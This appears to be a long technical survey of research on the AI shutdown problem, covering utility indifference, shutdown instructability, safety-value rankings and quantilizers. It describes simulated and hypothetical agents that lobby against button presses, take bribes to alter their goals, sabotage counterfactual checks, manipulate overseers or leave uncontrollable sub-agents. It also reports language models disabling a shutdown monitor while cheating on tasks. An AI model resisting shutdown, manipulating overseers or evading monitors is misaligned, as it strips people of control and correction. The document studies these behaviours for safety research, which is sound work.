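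Holtman simulated the coin toss as a gamble in which the agent builds either 20 cars or none, instead of the normal 10, with an arm that presses the button after a loss. An agent with the 2015 formula gambled even when its chance of winning was only 0.3. Holtman's agent refused to gamble when that chance was below 0.5. At better odds it still built the arm, because it ignores what the arm does, so it could still cause a press. Holtman's answer is to make building an arm use up resources.

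The factory agent is also as sensitive to small gains as Carey's machine. It was willing to both press and disable the button when either action raised that step's production by 1 percent, but did neither when they cut production by 1 percent. Holtman therefore relies on engineers to make the button hard to tamper with, for example by having the agent's core treat the button as pressed if regular signed messages from a control center stop arriving.

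### Why it protects its goals but not its machines

Holtman also proved that the agent has an incentive to preserve R_S, a result that the 2015 model could not express. To see why, suppose that at the moment of a press, pursuing R_N would bring 100 and pursuing R_S would bring 50.

| | Earned after the press, by R_S | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and machinery intact | 50 | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 |
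| Agent has altered its shutdown goal | 30 | 100 − 50 = 50 | 80 |
| Agent has let its machinery decay | 30 | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 |

The subtracted term measures what an agent with the original R_S could earn. An agent that has altered its own R_S falls short of that benchmark, and the correction does not make up the difference. If the agent's machinery has decayed, an agent with the original R_S could do no better, so the benchmark falls too and the correction covers the loss.

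The proof compares two actions that are identical except that one changes R_S enough to change later behavior. As long as there is some chance of a press, the agent prefers the action that leaves R_S alone. In the simulations, the agent was indifferent to an edit that raised the reward for petrol cars after a press from −2 to 0.5, because electric cars, at 1 each, would still have earned more. It refused an edit that raised the reward to 1 or more.

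A large enough bribe can overcome this preference, however. In one simulation, a visitor called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, then started lobbying to delay the button press. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, which raised the bribe needed to 5,006 cars. But a very large penalty could make the agent devote many resources to guarding against remote dangers such as meteorites. Such a penalty also helps blackmailers, who could extract a couple of cars from the agent with a barely credible threat to edit its goals.

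The proof that the agent behaves properly before and after a press rests on three assumptions:

- The agent always has a best action that leaves its stored reward function untouched, so nothing in its world can overwrite that function or bribe the agent to change it.
- The rewards themselves don't depend on which function the agent stores.
- The rest of the world can't detect which function the agent stores.

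Holtman found that the agent would try to make the third assumption false. The agent can build a device that reads its hardware and sabotages electric car production if it finds pure R_S there. Because the real agent always stores the combined function, the device is triggered only in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate V(R_S). If the sabotage cuts V(R_S) from 50 to 20, a press brings the agent 50 + 100 − 20 = 130 instead of 100. In the simulations, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press.

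Arbital's entry warned of this danger in any formula that subtracts a utility function. Holtman revised the correction term so that the imagined agents store the same combined function as the real agent but act on only part of it, which leaves no difference for the detector to find. The revised version also needs only the first of the three assumptions.

### Fining the agent for losing its ability to stop

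The correction term does not protect machinery, so Holtman also changed the normal goal. The new R_N subtracts 10,000 whenever V(R_S) falls below 5, which means an agent pursuing the shutdown goal could no longer do a minimally decent job of it. With this penalty, the factory agent gave up one car to save its electric production line. When it built a second assembly line, it always chose the kind with a stop function.

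This is consistent with the 2015 theorem that an indifferent agent will not spend resources to keep its successors obedient. The agent still plans as though nobody will press the button, but a working shutdown now counts toward its normal goal, so it spends resources on having one. The penalty and its threshold determine how much normal work the agent will give up for safe shutdown, which the two original utility functions did not specify.

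Holtman also tried multiplying the correction term by 0.9, so that the agent's earlier decisions give some weight to what happens after a press. In the machinery example, where the chance of a press is even, leaving out the stop control is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000 + 990) = 45, and including it is worth 0.5 × 99.9 + 0.5 × 89.91, or about 94.9, so the agent includes it. But the agent would now get 99.9 if it could ensure that nobody pressed the button, so it would give up almost 5 units of normal work to prevent a press. The factory agent likewise built the stoppable line and lobbied a little.

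The penalty covers only what R_S measures. Holtman gives the example of a sub-agent that runs a production line for petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, not engines, so the main agent has no incentive to give this sub-agent a stop function. A broader penalty, for creating any sub-agent that nobody can stop, would need definitions of "sub-agent" and "stop" without loopholes. Holtman illustrates the difficulty with a club, founded and subsidized by the agent, where people build petrol engines for fun. After someone presses the stop button, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it isn't clear whether the agent should also disband the club or stop its members from starting another with their own money.

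### Goals that people can keep updating

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaces the button with a terminal through which people can upload a new reward function as often as they like. A fixed outer function, the container, returns the reward given by the latest upload, the payload. When the payload changes, the container adds the value of continuing with the old payload and subtracts the value of continuing with the new one.

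Holtman proves two properties of this agent. It always acts as it would if the current payload were going to last forever, provided the terminal correctly reports the previous payload. It also acts the same way no matter who or what controls future uploads, provided the signal inside its core affects the outside world only through the agent's own actions. A version that learns about its world has the second property from the moment it is switched on, because the property concerns the agent's internal calculations, not the accuracy of its predictions. Neither result is about successors, and Holtman relies on the 2019 paper for the claim that the agent will protect its container.

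The first property has a side effect that Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, the factory agent could pause production for a step to build extra petrol-car machinery. It did so at the sixth step, just before people switched it to electric cars, and never used the machinery. Like Armstrong's agent waiting for its 11 units, it prepared for a future it could predict would not happen. Holtman compares the agent to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies under a failed policy until the policy ends, and considers this blindness useful because it leaves the people above it in control.

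People's reactions in the imagined future can also give the agent a reason to delay the upload. In another simulation, people who see the factory still making petrol cars after an upload conclude that it is broken and attack it, which permanently disables petrol production. The real agent obeys the upload, so the attack never happens. But to work out its compensation, the agent imagines a version of itself that ignores the upload, and people attack that version. This makes the compensation smaller, so the agent may do better by delaying the upload. It lobbied for a delay when each lobbying action could postpone the upload by 0.4 to 0.8 of a step, but not when each action could postpone it by less than that, or by a full step or more. Holtman found it encouraging that the most powerful agents did not lobby, though the pattern comes from one toy world.

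*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, an Alignment Forum post, finds a similar weakness in the counterfactual approach generally. The agent ignores most of what will probably happen, so it forms strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. The writer was unsure whether any form of indifference avoids this.

Holtman also extended the fine so that the agent must stay able to serve many possible payloads, such as making paperclips instead of cars. Holtman expects that in an uncertain world with limited resources, this will favor sub-agents that the main agent can easily stop or redirect. But the 2020 paper describes the mathematics of safe sub-agents as "still largely open", partly because models with many agents become very complex. It notes that in some competitive situations an agent can win by building a sub-agent that nobody can stop.

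### Did the 2015 paper make the problem look too hard?

Holtman has complained that the 2015 paper started a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard. Holtman has since backed away from the objection to its "Platonic" utility function and now says the main mistake was using a conditional probability where the formula needed a counterfactual. Some readers call the 2019 paper "Holtman's neglected result", and Holtman accepts that its dense mathematics is partly to blame.

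The complaint is partly fair. Soares and colleagues proved that one formula fails and only conjectured that similar ones would. Holtman's correction term works even when the button is certain to be pressed, removes the incentive to take bad gambles on the coin, and gives the agent a reason to preserve its shutdown goal.

The successor requirement is a separate problem. Counterfactual reasoning does not change the stop control's arithmetic, and Holtman's own agent protected its machinery only once the penalty was part of its normal goal. Holtman's proof covers later versions of the agent itself, provided that nothing overwrites the agent's goals or rewards it enough for changing them. For separate machines, the evidence is simulations of one factory, and the engine line is a case the penalty does not cover.

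Advanced agents will usually want to keep some control over their sub-agents because their plans may change, and Holtman's 2019 paper assumes that this will be enough to meet the requirement in that case. That is plausible, but it gives the agent a reason to build machines that stop when the agent itself wants them to. After a press, an agent that follows R_S has no objection to more petrol engines, so it could leave the engine line running even if the line had a stop function.

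## What must be assumed for indifference to work, 2023 to 2026

Holtman's engine line can keep running after the agent that built it has obeyed a shutdown order. Carey and Everitt (2023) do not count this as a successful shutdown, because they require the agent and all its sub-agents to stop. They then work out what must be true of the agent, its environment and its human supervisor for utility indifference to produce successful shutdowns.

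Their model keeps the two decisions and the button of the 2015 model, but separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. An agent may therefore try to stop and fail because it has built sub-agents that ignore it. The model also gives the person a utility function, with zero as a neutral level, to show whether the person pressed the button when they needed to.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

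Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if three conditions hold:

- **Obedience:** if the person presses the button, the agent and its sub-agents stop.
- **Vigilance:** the person presses the button whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse for them than a shutdown.
- **Caution:** a shutdown would leave the person at or above the neutral level on average. This excludes an agent that makes itself so indispensable that nobody dares switch it off.

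They prove that the outcome with such an agent is, on average, worth at least zero to the person, where zero is neutral. When continuing would be worse than a shutdown, a vigilant person presses the button and an obedient agent stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as a shutdown, which caution guarantees is worth at least zero.

An agent is *weakly* shutdown instructable if it meets the same conditions but obeys only in situations that can actually arise. For example, if the person never presses the button on a Sunday, a weakly instructable agent might ignore a Sunday press that a fully instructable agent would obey. The difference matters if the person's habits change.

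### What Proposition 16 assumes

Proposition 16 concerns an agent with the 2015 correction term and a shutdown utility that subtracts an amount k if anything keeps running after a press. For some value of k, the agent is weakly shutdown instructable, provided that:

1. every first action that is best for normal work, assuming no press, leaves the person vigilant;
2. after every such first action, the agent still has some way to obey;
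3. whatever the agent does, a press and no press both have a positive probability;
4. whatever the agent does, a shutdown leaves the person at or above neutral on average.

The proof mostly combines these assumptions. The 2015 result implies that the agent picks a first action that is best for normal work if nobody presses the button. The first condition then gives vigilance, the second guarantees that an obedient way to continue exists, and the fourth gives caution. A large enough k then makes the agent prefer the obedient way.

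Indifference makes the agent willing to stop, but the proposition assumes that it is able to. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the agent must be able to obey at the second step however it behaved at the first, even if it built sub-agents.

The construction agent fails this test because it leaves out the stop control and then cannot halt the machines. Raising k doesn't help, since the correction term adds back whatever the shutdown utility subtracts. Proposition 16 is therefore compatible with Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper. It covers the cases in which the agent can neglect its successors without harm because they can be stopped anyway.

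Engineers could try to make the second condition true from outside, for example by letting the agent build only from parts with a cut-off already installed. The engineers would then be meeting the successor requirement, with no contribution from the agent's utility function.

### An obedient agent that does harm

Carey and Everitt also describe a case in which the agent can always obey and indifference still fails. A person is equally likely to want the agent on or off. If the agent leaves the person alone, they press the button exactly when they want it off. If the agent manipulates them, they fail to press the button half the time when they want it off. The agent's normal utility is 1 for staying on, plus a bonus γ for manipulating, much as a chatbot might earn more conversation time by manipulating its user's feelings.

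The paper's payoff formula for the person appears to have two digits swapped. The values below reproduce the average of −1/4 that Carey and Everitt report.

| What the person wants | Probability | Without manipulation | With manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on | 1/2 | on, +1 | on, +1 |
| Agent off, and they would press even if manipulated | 1/4 | off, 0 | off, 0 |
| Agent off, but manipulation would keep them from pressing | 1/4 | off, 0 | on, −3 |
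| Average for the person | | 1/2 | −1/4 |

An indifferent agent chooses to manipulate because it values that outcome at 1 + γ and the alternative at 1. It then obeys every press of the shutdown button, but the person would have done better to shut it down at the start.

This case breaks the first condition, on vigilance, and has nothing to do with sub-agents. The agent's influence on the person is a side effect of something it gains from anyway, not an attempt to protect itself from the button. The 2015 proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that an indifferent agent won't give up normal utility to influence a press.

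### Planning for both positions of the button

Carey and Everitt get a better result for successors from *causal indifference*, which they credit to Jessica Taylor (2016). The agent evaluates each plan in two imagined worlds, one where something outside its control leaves the button unpressed and one where something outside its control presses it. It adds the plan's normal utility in the first world to its shutdown utility in the second.

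Since the imagined worlds fix the position of the button, the agent has no reason to influence it. The counterfactual repair for the coin toss had the same feature, but it still compensated the agent for a shutdown. Causal indifference pays no compensation, so the damage doesn't cancel. In the machinery example, the scores are

- without a stop control: 100 + (−1000) = −900
- with a stop control: 99.9 + 0 = 99.9

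and the agent writes the control.

Proposition 17 generalizes this. If at least one obedient policy exists, and if the best policies ensure vigilance and caution for every large enough k, then causal indifference makes the agent fully shutdown instructable for some value of k. The first assumption is much weaker than its counterpart in Proposition 16, because it requires only that some way of working keeps the machines stoppable, not necessarily the agent's preferred way of doing its normal work.

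Someone still has to choose k, which sets how much normal work the agent will give up for a reliable shutdown. In the proof, k must be more than twice the largest normal utility available, divided by the probability that a disobedient policy leaves something running after the shutdown button is pressed. If the largest normal utility is 100 and a sub-agent fails to stop one time in a million, k must exceed 200 million. An agent with a k that large would also give up a great deal of work to remove very small risks. Soares and colleagues rejected an agent that preserves its shutdown behavior no matter what because of a similar worry.

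Causal indifference also fails in the manipulation example. The agent again collects the bonus γ, because the imagined worlds leave out how manipulation affects whether the person presses the button.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm avoids both problems by making obedience, vigilance and caution hard constraints, so the agent maximizes its reward only among policies that satisfy all three. The guarantee follows from the definition, and it covers sub-agents because obedience does. But vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. As Carey and Everitt point out, anyone who could write that function down could build an agent to maximize it, and would have much less need for an off switch.

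### Indifference and sensible bets

Exact indifference has a cost even for an agent that never builds anything. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, an online post from 2023 or earlier, proves that it conflicts with a basic form of good judgment. The proof uses two conditions on an agent with normal utility U_N:

- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions lead to the same probability of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U_N.
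- **Weak indifference:** if one action has a higher expected U_N than another given a press, and also a higher one given no press, the agent prefers it, whatever the two actions do to the probability of a press.

The second condition expresses the idea that the agent shouldn't pay to change the odds of a press. The post's example involves two countries at war and a courier who carries bets between them. A commenter translated it into an agent that can look dangerous or safe to its evaluators, and can either start a long project or do work that is easy to interrupt. With the post's numbers, the four combinations are:

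| Action | Chance of a press | U_N if no press | U_N if press | Expected U_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look dangerous, long project | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Look dangerous, interruptible work | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Look safe, interruptible work | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Look safe, long project | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The two conditions together force the agent's preferences into a circle:

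1. If it looks dangerous, it prefers interruptible work to the long project (0.8 against 0.1, with the same chance of a press).
2. It prefers looking safe with interruptible work to looking dangerous with interruptible work (0.0 beats −0.1, and 1.0 beats 0.9).
3. If it looks safe, it prefers the long project to interruptible work (0.8 against 0.1).
4. It prefers looking dangerous with the long project to looking safe with the long project (1.0 beats 0.9, and 0.0 beats −0.1).

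The fourth step leads back to the option the agent rejected in the first step. The post shows how to build the same cycle for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes, so no agent can always satisfy both conditions without circular preferences.

The 2015 agent avoids the circle by ranking actions on the "no press" column alone, but this makes it bet badly. It looks dangerous and starts the long project, which is worth 0.1, although interruptible work would bring 0.8 at the same risk of a press. According to the post, it would also bet against a press at arbitrarily bad odds, much as Armstrong's agent bet on its random device.

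The 2015 proof covers a single formula, while the impossibility proof covers every agent whose preferences aren't circular, whatever formula produces them, including agents that don't maximize a utility function. How much the impossibility proof shows about the 2015 requirements depends on whether its two conditions state them correctly, and the post presents those conditions only as consequences of one possible formalization.

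The same commenter argued that designers shouldn't want the sane pure bets condition at all. Suppose an AI is using nanomedicine to make people more intelligent. It can either run careful studies or release a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. Both plans carry almost no risk that someone will press the shutdown button, and the virus works faster, so an AI that meets the condition would prefer the virus. I find this a persuasive objection to applying the condition everywhere, and the post itself recommends looking for agents that break one of the conditions in limited, harmless ways.

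The proof doesn't address the successor requirement, because none of the four actions builds anything and shutdown utility never appears. If anything, both conditions work against that requirement. They refer only to U_N, so if leaving out a stop control raises U_N slightly whether or not the button is pressed, an agent following either condition would leave it out.

The commenter also sketched a rule much like causal indifference, with adjustable weights on the two imagined worlds, and asked whether one could prove that an agent able to modify itself would keep following it. Proposition 17 doesn't settle this, because the agent in Carey and Everitt's model can build sub-agents but can't replace its own decision rule. The theorem that maximizers keep their utility functions doesn't settle it either, because the commenter's rule doesn't seem to correspond to maximizing any utility function.

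### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in 2026, gives up indifference and ranks several safety goals above the task. The setting is an off-switch game in which an assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval or turn itself off. The assistant has five scores, in order of priority:

1. deferring to the person by waiting for approval
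2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding large or irreversible effects
5. doing its task

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores. Because the task score has an upper limit, the weights can be set far enough apart that no gain on the task makes up for a safety loss. This settles how to weigh safety against normal work, which the 2015 paper left open. For example, if task utility runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest loss that should count on the fourth score is 0.01, that score needs more than 200 times the weight of the task. A loss smaller than 0.01 could still be outweighed, so Nayebi suggests rounding the fourth score to make losses come in steps.

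Nayebi proves that the best policy in the one-round game always waits for approval when it can. Carey considered near-constant deference a defect, but Nayebi intends it.

The multi-round game adds an action called *spawn*, which starts a new agent with whatever code the assistant supplies. An assistant counts as corrigible only if every agent it spawns is also corrigible in all later rounds. Nayebi meets this requirement by defining *spawn* so that the new agent inherits the five scores. The theorem therefore assumes that spawning preserves the scores, and doesn't show that an assistant with a free choice would pass them on.

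An assistant may also be able to create agents without using *spawn*. Nayebi's list of possible actions includes writing, and a program that the assistant writes and someone else later runs is also a successor. The second score wouldn't necessarily reflect this, because it measures whether the assistant's own switch works, and in the model the rest of the world continues after the assistant is off.

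Nayebi's treatment of self-modification is stronger because the fourth score can include a check on whether the assistant's scores and weights have changed. An assistant that rewrote them would get a lower fourth score, and no task reward could make up for the loss.

The many-round theorem also limits how often an imperfectly trained assistant will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. But it requires each safety margin to exceed an amount that depends on the discount factor, which is how much the assistant values the next round relative to the current one. Nayebi's constraints on the weights keep the smallest margin below a fifth of the largest possible score per round, so the theorem covers only assistants with a discount factor below 1/11. Its bound on failures also grows more than elevenfold with each round. After ten rounds, the bound has multiplied the assistant's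 error, measured relative to the margins, by more than 2.5 billion.

### Checking an agent after a change

If an attacker overwrites the five scores, the agent's descendants may no longer inherit them. Nayebi therefore asks whether inspecting a modified agent could establish that it is still safe, and proves in Proposition 4 that no algorithm can decide this for every agent and environment. Such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes.

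For any program, one can build an agent that runs it and then disables its own off switch if the program finishes. Anyone with a method for telling whether such an agent will ever misbehave could also tell whether the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general method for that exists. Nayebi extends the result to checkers aided by current proposals for overseeing advanced AI, such as debates between AI systems.

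This rules out a universal test for successors, whether people or the agent would apply it. It may still be possible to prove that a particular successor is safe, and an agent could limit itself to building successors that come with such a proof.

Nayebi also identifies a case that can be checked. According to Proposition 5, a randomized algorithm can determine in a reasonable time whether an agent will violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps, as long as that number isn't too large compared with the length of the agent's description. The algorithm can do this without revealing anything about the agent except the verdict, which would let a company keep its model private.

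However, a successor that waits until the inspection period ends to commit a violation will pass. The proposition also defines a safe agent as one with exactly zero chance of a violation during that period. In practice, a checker that samples test runs can show that such violations are rare, but not that their chance is zero. For example, an agent that disables its switch only if it guesses a 100-digit password at random would pass any feasible number of tests.

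### A penalty for successors that resist correction

Hudson starts from an ordinary goal and changes how the agent scores its actions. Suppose an agent is heading for a target and has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. Going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses any request and 4 if it accepts. Taking a detour to press a button that disables requests is worth 9 either way. The agent will go straight and refuse. If its designers forbid refusal, it will take the detour, because 9 is more than 4.

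Hudson lets the agent refuse shutdown without penalty, but scores every action as though the agent had refused and adds a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 1, going straight and accepting scores 11, while the detour scores at most 10. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown on the way. It also considers only the immediate score of each action, so it has no other reason to keep itself running.

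Indifference needs two additions to cover successors. An agent with an ordinary goal has a reason to prefer helpers that people can't redirect, so Hudson scores each action as though the agent could also refuse updates to its helpers. A correctable helper then looks as useful as an uncorrectable one. Hudson also subtracts a penalty for any action that creates an uncorrectable agent, larger than the difference between the best and worst values any action could have.

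According to Theorem 3.6, the resulting goal is corrigible and gives the agent a reason to create only agents whose goals are also corrigible and give them the same reason. In the machinery example, the penalty would far exceed the 0.1 units saved by leaving out the stop control, so the agent would include the control.

The theorem assumes that the designers have a complete list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents. Hudson leaves a general definition of such actions to later work and suggests, as a short-term approximation, penalizing any action that trains a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. This penalty wouldn't cover the construction agent, which can write ordinary control software without training anything. Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties applies to anything else the list omits.

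The theorem also assumes, roughly, that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds, which resembles the fairness assumption of Demski and colleagues. Hudson says the method does not reduce performance before anyone requests an update, but the comparison is with an agent whose goal already includes the penalty. Compared with an agent that has the original goal, the agent gives up whatever it would have gained from uncorrectable successors.

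A separate theorem covers changes to the agent's own goal. The agent receives its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries it out, so if the action changes the agent's goal, the change comes too late to affect the reward. The agent therefore has no incentive to tamper with its goal for a higher score.

Hudson's experiments support the basic method. In one simulated grid, a shutdown request came in about 90 percent of runs. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown about that often, while agents trained in other ways accepted it in fewer than 10 percent of runs. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. The models disabled the monitor 73 percent of the time when they pursued the ordinary goal and 1 percent of the time when their instructions described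 the transformed one. The experiments don't test Theorem 3.6, because no agent in them built another agent.

### Leaving successors out of the problem

Other recent work sets successors aside. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2024 version of the shutdown problem, as Thorstad presents it, requires agents to shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. An agent could meet these requirements and still leave its machinery running. Thorstad explicitly sets aside the part of the 2015 definition that would rule this out.

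Thorstad complains that solutions to even this narrower problem make agents less useful. The main example is a method that Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues developed in 2026. They train agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths, so that an agent has no reason to prolong its own operation. The agent still tries to do as well as it can within any given length.

The test takes place in a grid where an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game. In Thorstad's version, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent trained by the new method extends the game only about half the time. The loss has no upper limit. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long game 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the other would average 50.5.

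Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail for evasion. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores that it can make the game longer. Weak indifference deliberately makes an agent ignore its own effect on the chance that a button is pressed.

Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing an agent's performance with the best possible for the length of game it ends up playing, and their agents are nearly optimal on that measure. According to Thorstad, they recognize that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which the expected number of coins captures better. Thorstad reads them as accepting some loss of competence in return for safe shutdown behavior. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown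 when it matters. Thorstad argues that the existing case for a catastrophic level of resistance needs substantial further assumptions and evidence.

Hudson argues that Thornley's approach can reduce performance and still fall short of corrigibility, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. Neither criticism includes the extra work of keeping successors stoppable, such as the 0.1 units for the stop control, because Thornley's version of the problem doesn't require stoppable successors.

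## Quantilizers as proposed in 2015, and why they looked more stable

Utility indifference changes what an agent maximizes, but the agent still searches for the best action. Jessica Taylor, the MIRI researcher who developed causal indifference, proposed changing the search itself. Taylor posted the idea online in September 2015, as LessWrong's *Quantilization* records, and wrote it up for a workshop in 2016.

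Taylor started with the problem of a utility function that leaves something out. The paper's abstract gives the example of a maximizer told to win money on the stock market. Its utility function counts only profit, so the agent ignores whether it causes a market crash. MIRI's announcement of the paper adds a medical example, in which a system told to cure cancer lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness.

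Such omissions do little damage while an agent sticks to ordinary actions, because ordinary ways of making money seldom crash markets. But a maximizer searches all its possible actions for the one with the highest score, and an action that scores far above all the ordinary ones is likely to be strange. Taylor's remedy keeps the flawed utility function but limits how far the agent can depart from ordinary behavior.

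### How a quantilizer picks an action

A *quantilizer* has a utility function U and a *base distribution*, p, which gives every action a probability. For example, p(a) could be the probability that a person in the agent's position would take action a. The designers also choose a fraction q, greater than 0 and no greater than 1. The agent then follows three steps:

1. It ranks all its actions by expected utility.
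2. It goes down the list from the top, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q. If the last action would push the total past q, the agent counts only the part of that action's probability that fits.
3. It picks one of the counted actions at random, giving each a probability equal to the amount counted for it, divided by q.

Suppose a stock-trading agent has q = 0.1 and five possible actions. The figures are invented, and profits are in millions of dollars.

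| Action | Base probability | Expected profit | Amount counted | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger a crash and bet on it | 0.001 | 5.00 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Research undervalued companies | 0.059 | 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.59 |
| Follow an analyst's tips | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Buy an index fund | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade on a hunch | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The first two actions use 0.06 of the available 0.1, leaving 0.04 for the third. The agent will probably do some research or follow some tips. It triggers a crash one time in a hundred, whereas a maximizer would trigger one every time.

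If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, the agent turns into a maximizer that considers only actions with nonzero base probability. In this example, that happens once q is 0.001 or less, because the crash alone then fills the whole quota.

### The ceiling on hidden cost

The *hidden cost* of an action, c(a), is the harm it does that the quantilizer's utility function does not register. The quantilizer cannot avoid hidden costs directly, since it has no information about them. Taylor's guarantee is that its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost of acting on the base distribution. The proof is short:

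1. The agent never counts more than p(a) for any action. Its probability of choosing that action, Q(a), is the amount counted divided by q, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) gives Q(a)c(a) ≤ p(a)c(a)/q. This step requires c(a) to be zero or more, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.
3. Adding up over all actions gives the expected hidden cost on the left and 1/q times the base distribution's expected hidden cost on the right.

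In the trading example, suppose the crash costs other people 20 million dollars and the other actions harm nobody. A person acting on the base distribution triggers the crash one time in a thousand, so the base level of hidden cost is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 million dollars. The ceiling is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 million dollars for q = 0.1 and 0.02/0.01 = 2 million dollars for q = 0.01.

| Agent | Chance of a crash | Expected profit | Expected hidden cost | Profit minus hidden cost |
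|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.00 | −1.05 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 5.00 | 20.00 | −15.00 |

Both quantilizers reach their ceilings on expected harm exactly, because the only harmful action is also the one they rank highest. With the hidden harm included, the 0.1-quantilizer does better than imitation, but the 0.01-quantilizer does worse than an agent that stays switched off, even though its guarantee holds. The guarantee limits expected harm to a known multiple of the base level, so the designers still have to choose a q for which that multiple is acceptable.

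### What the guarantee needs

A ceiling set at a multiple of the base level is reassuring only if the base level is small. In the MIRI research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) call this the main problem with quantilizers. Designers need a base distribution from which a random action is safe, but whose top 1 percent will probably get the task done. For a hard task these aims conflict. If a person would hit on a working plan one time in a million, q has to be about a millionth before the agent is likely to find the plan, and the ceiling rises to a million times the base level.

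MIRI's announcement mentions a partial way around this, which it calls "targeted-impact" quantilization. The designers specify a restricted domain and require the agent to have a low impact only there.

The guarantee also requires hidden costs never to be negative, meaning that actions have no hidden benefits. Suppose half the actions under the base distribution do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good. The average hidden cost is zero, so the base distribution looks safe. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could choose only from the harmful half if those actions score better on U. Its expected hidden cost would then be 100, which is more than any multiple of the base distribution's average of zero.

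This could happen in practice if small, ordinary actions have large long-term consequences, some good and some bad, which cancel out for a person but not for an agent that selects among those actions. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers do poorly when common actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. They also do poorly in repeated games, because the 1/q ceiling applies to a single choice.

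Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives if hidden benefits are possible:

- **Hidden benefits have an upper limit, b.** The ceiling becomes k/q + b(1 − q)/q, where k is the base level of hidden cost. With k = 0.02 and q = 0.01, allowing hidden benefits of up to 1 raises the ceiling from 2 to 101.
- **Hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits have none.** Either pure maximizing or pure imitation now gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer between the two gives a worse one.
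- **Neither has a limit.** Only exact imitation has any guarantee.

So the guarantee suits tasks in which the utility function may overlook harm but is unlikely to overlook much good.

### The best choice against an adversary

Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing actions gives a better guarantee of this kind. The proof treats ignorance about hidden costs as a game against an adversary. The adversary sees the agent's probabilities and then assigns a hidden cost to each action, restricted only in that the expected cost under the base distribution must not exceed k.

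The adversary can make rare actions more harmful than common ones. If expected harm under the base distribution is limited to 0.02, the adversary can give an action with a base probability of 0.5 a hidden harm of at most 0.04. The maximum rises to 20 for an action with a base probability of 0.001, and to 20,000 for one with a base probability of one in a million.

If the adversary spends the whole budget on action a, that action has a hidden cost of k/p(a). An agent that takes it with probability S(a) has an expected hidden cost of k × S(a)/p(a). The adversary does best by spending the whole budget on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is t, the agent's worst-case expected hidden cost is t × k.

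To limit this worst case to k/q, an agent therefore must not make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A quantilizer gets as much utility as possible within that limit by making the best action as likely as the limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The result does not determine q. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post also by Carey, explains that varying q gives the best available trade-offs between utility and guaranteed hidden cost. Designers who want the highest guaranteed total can pick the q that maximizes expected utility minus k/q. In the trading example, that is q = 0.06. The agent then triggers the crash one time in sixty and otherwise does research, for a guaranteed total of about $0.24 million. If every value of q gave a guarantee below zero, the designers would do better to leave the agent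 switched off.

Other agents do much worse against the adversary. The maximizer makes the crash a thousand times as likely, so its worst case is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. An agent that takes an action with a base probability of zero has no limit on its worst case, because the adversary can make that action as harmful as it likes without using any of its budget. Carey points out that this affects a common method of combining imitation with optimization, maximizing a weighted sum of the two. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, any single action has a base probability of zero, and an agent that settles on one loses the guarantee.

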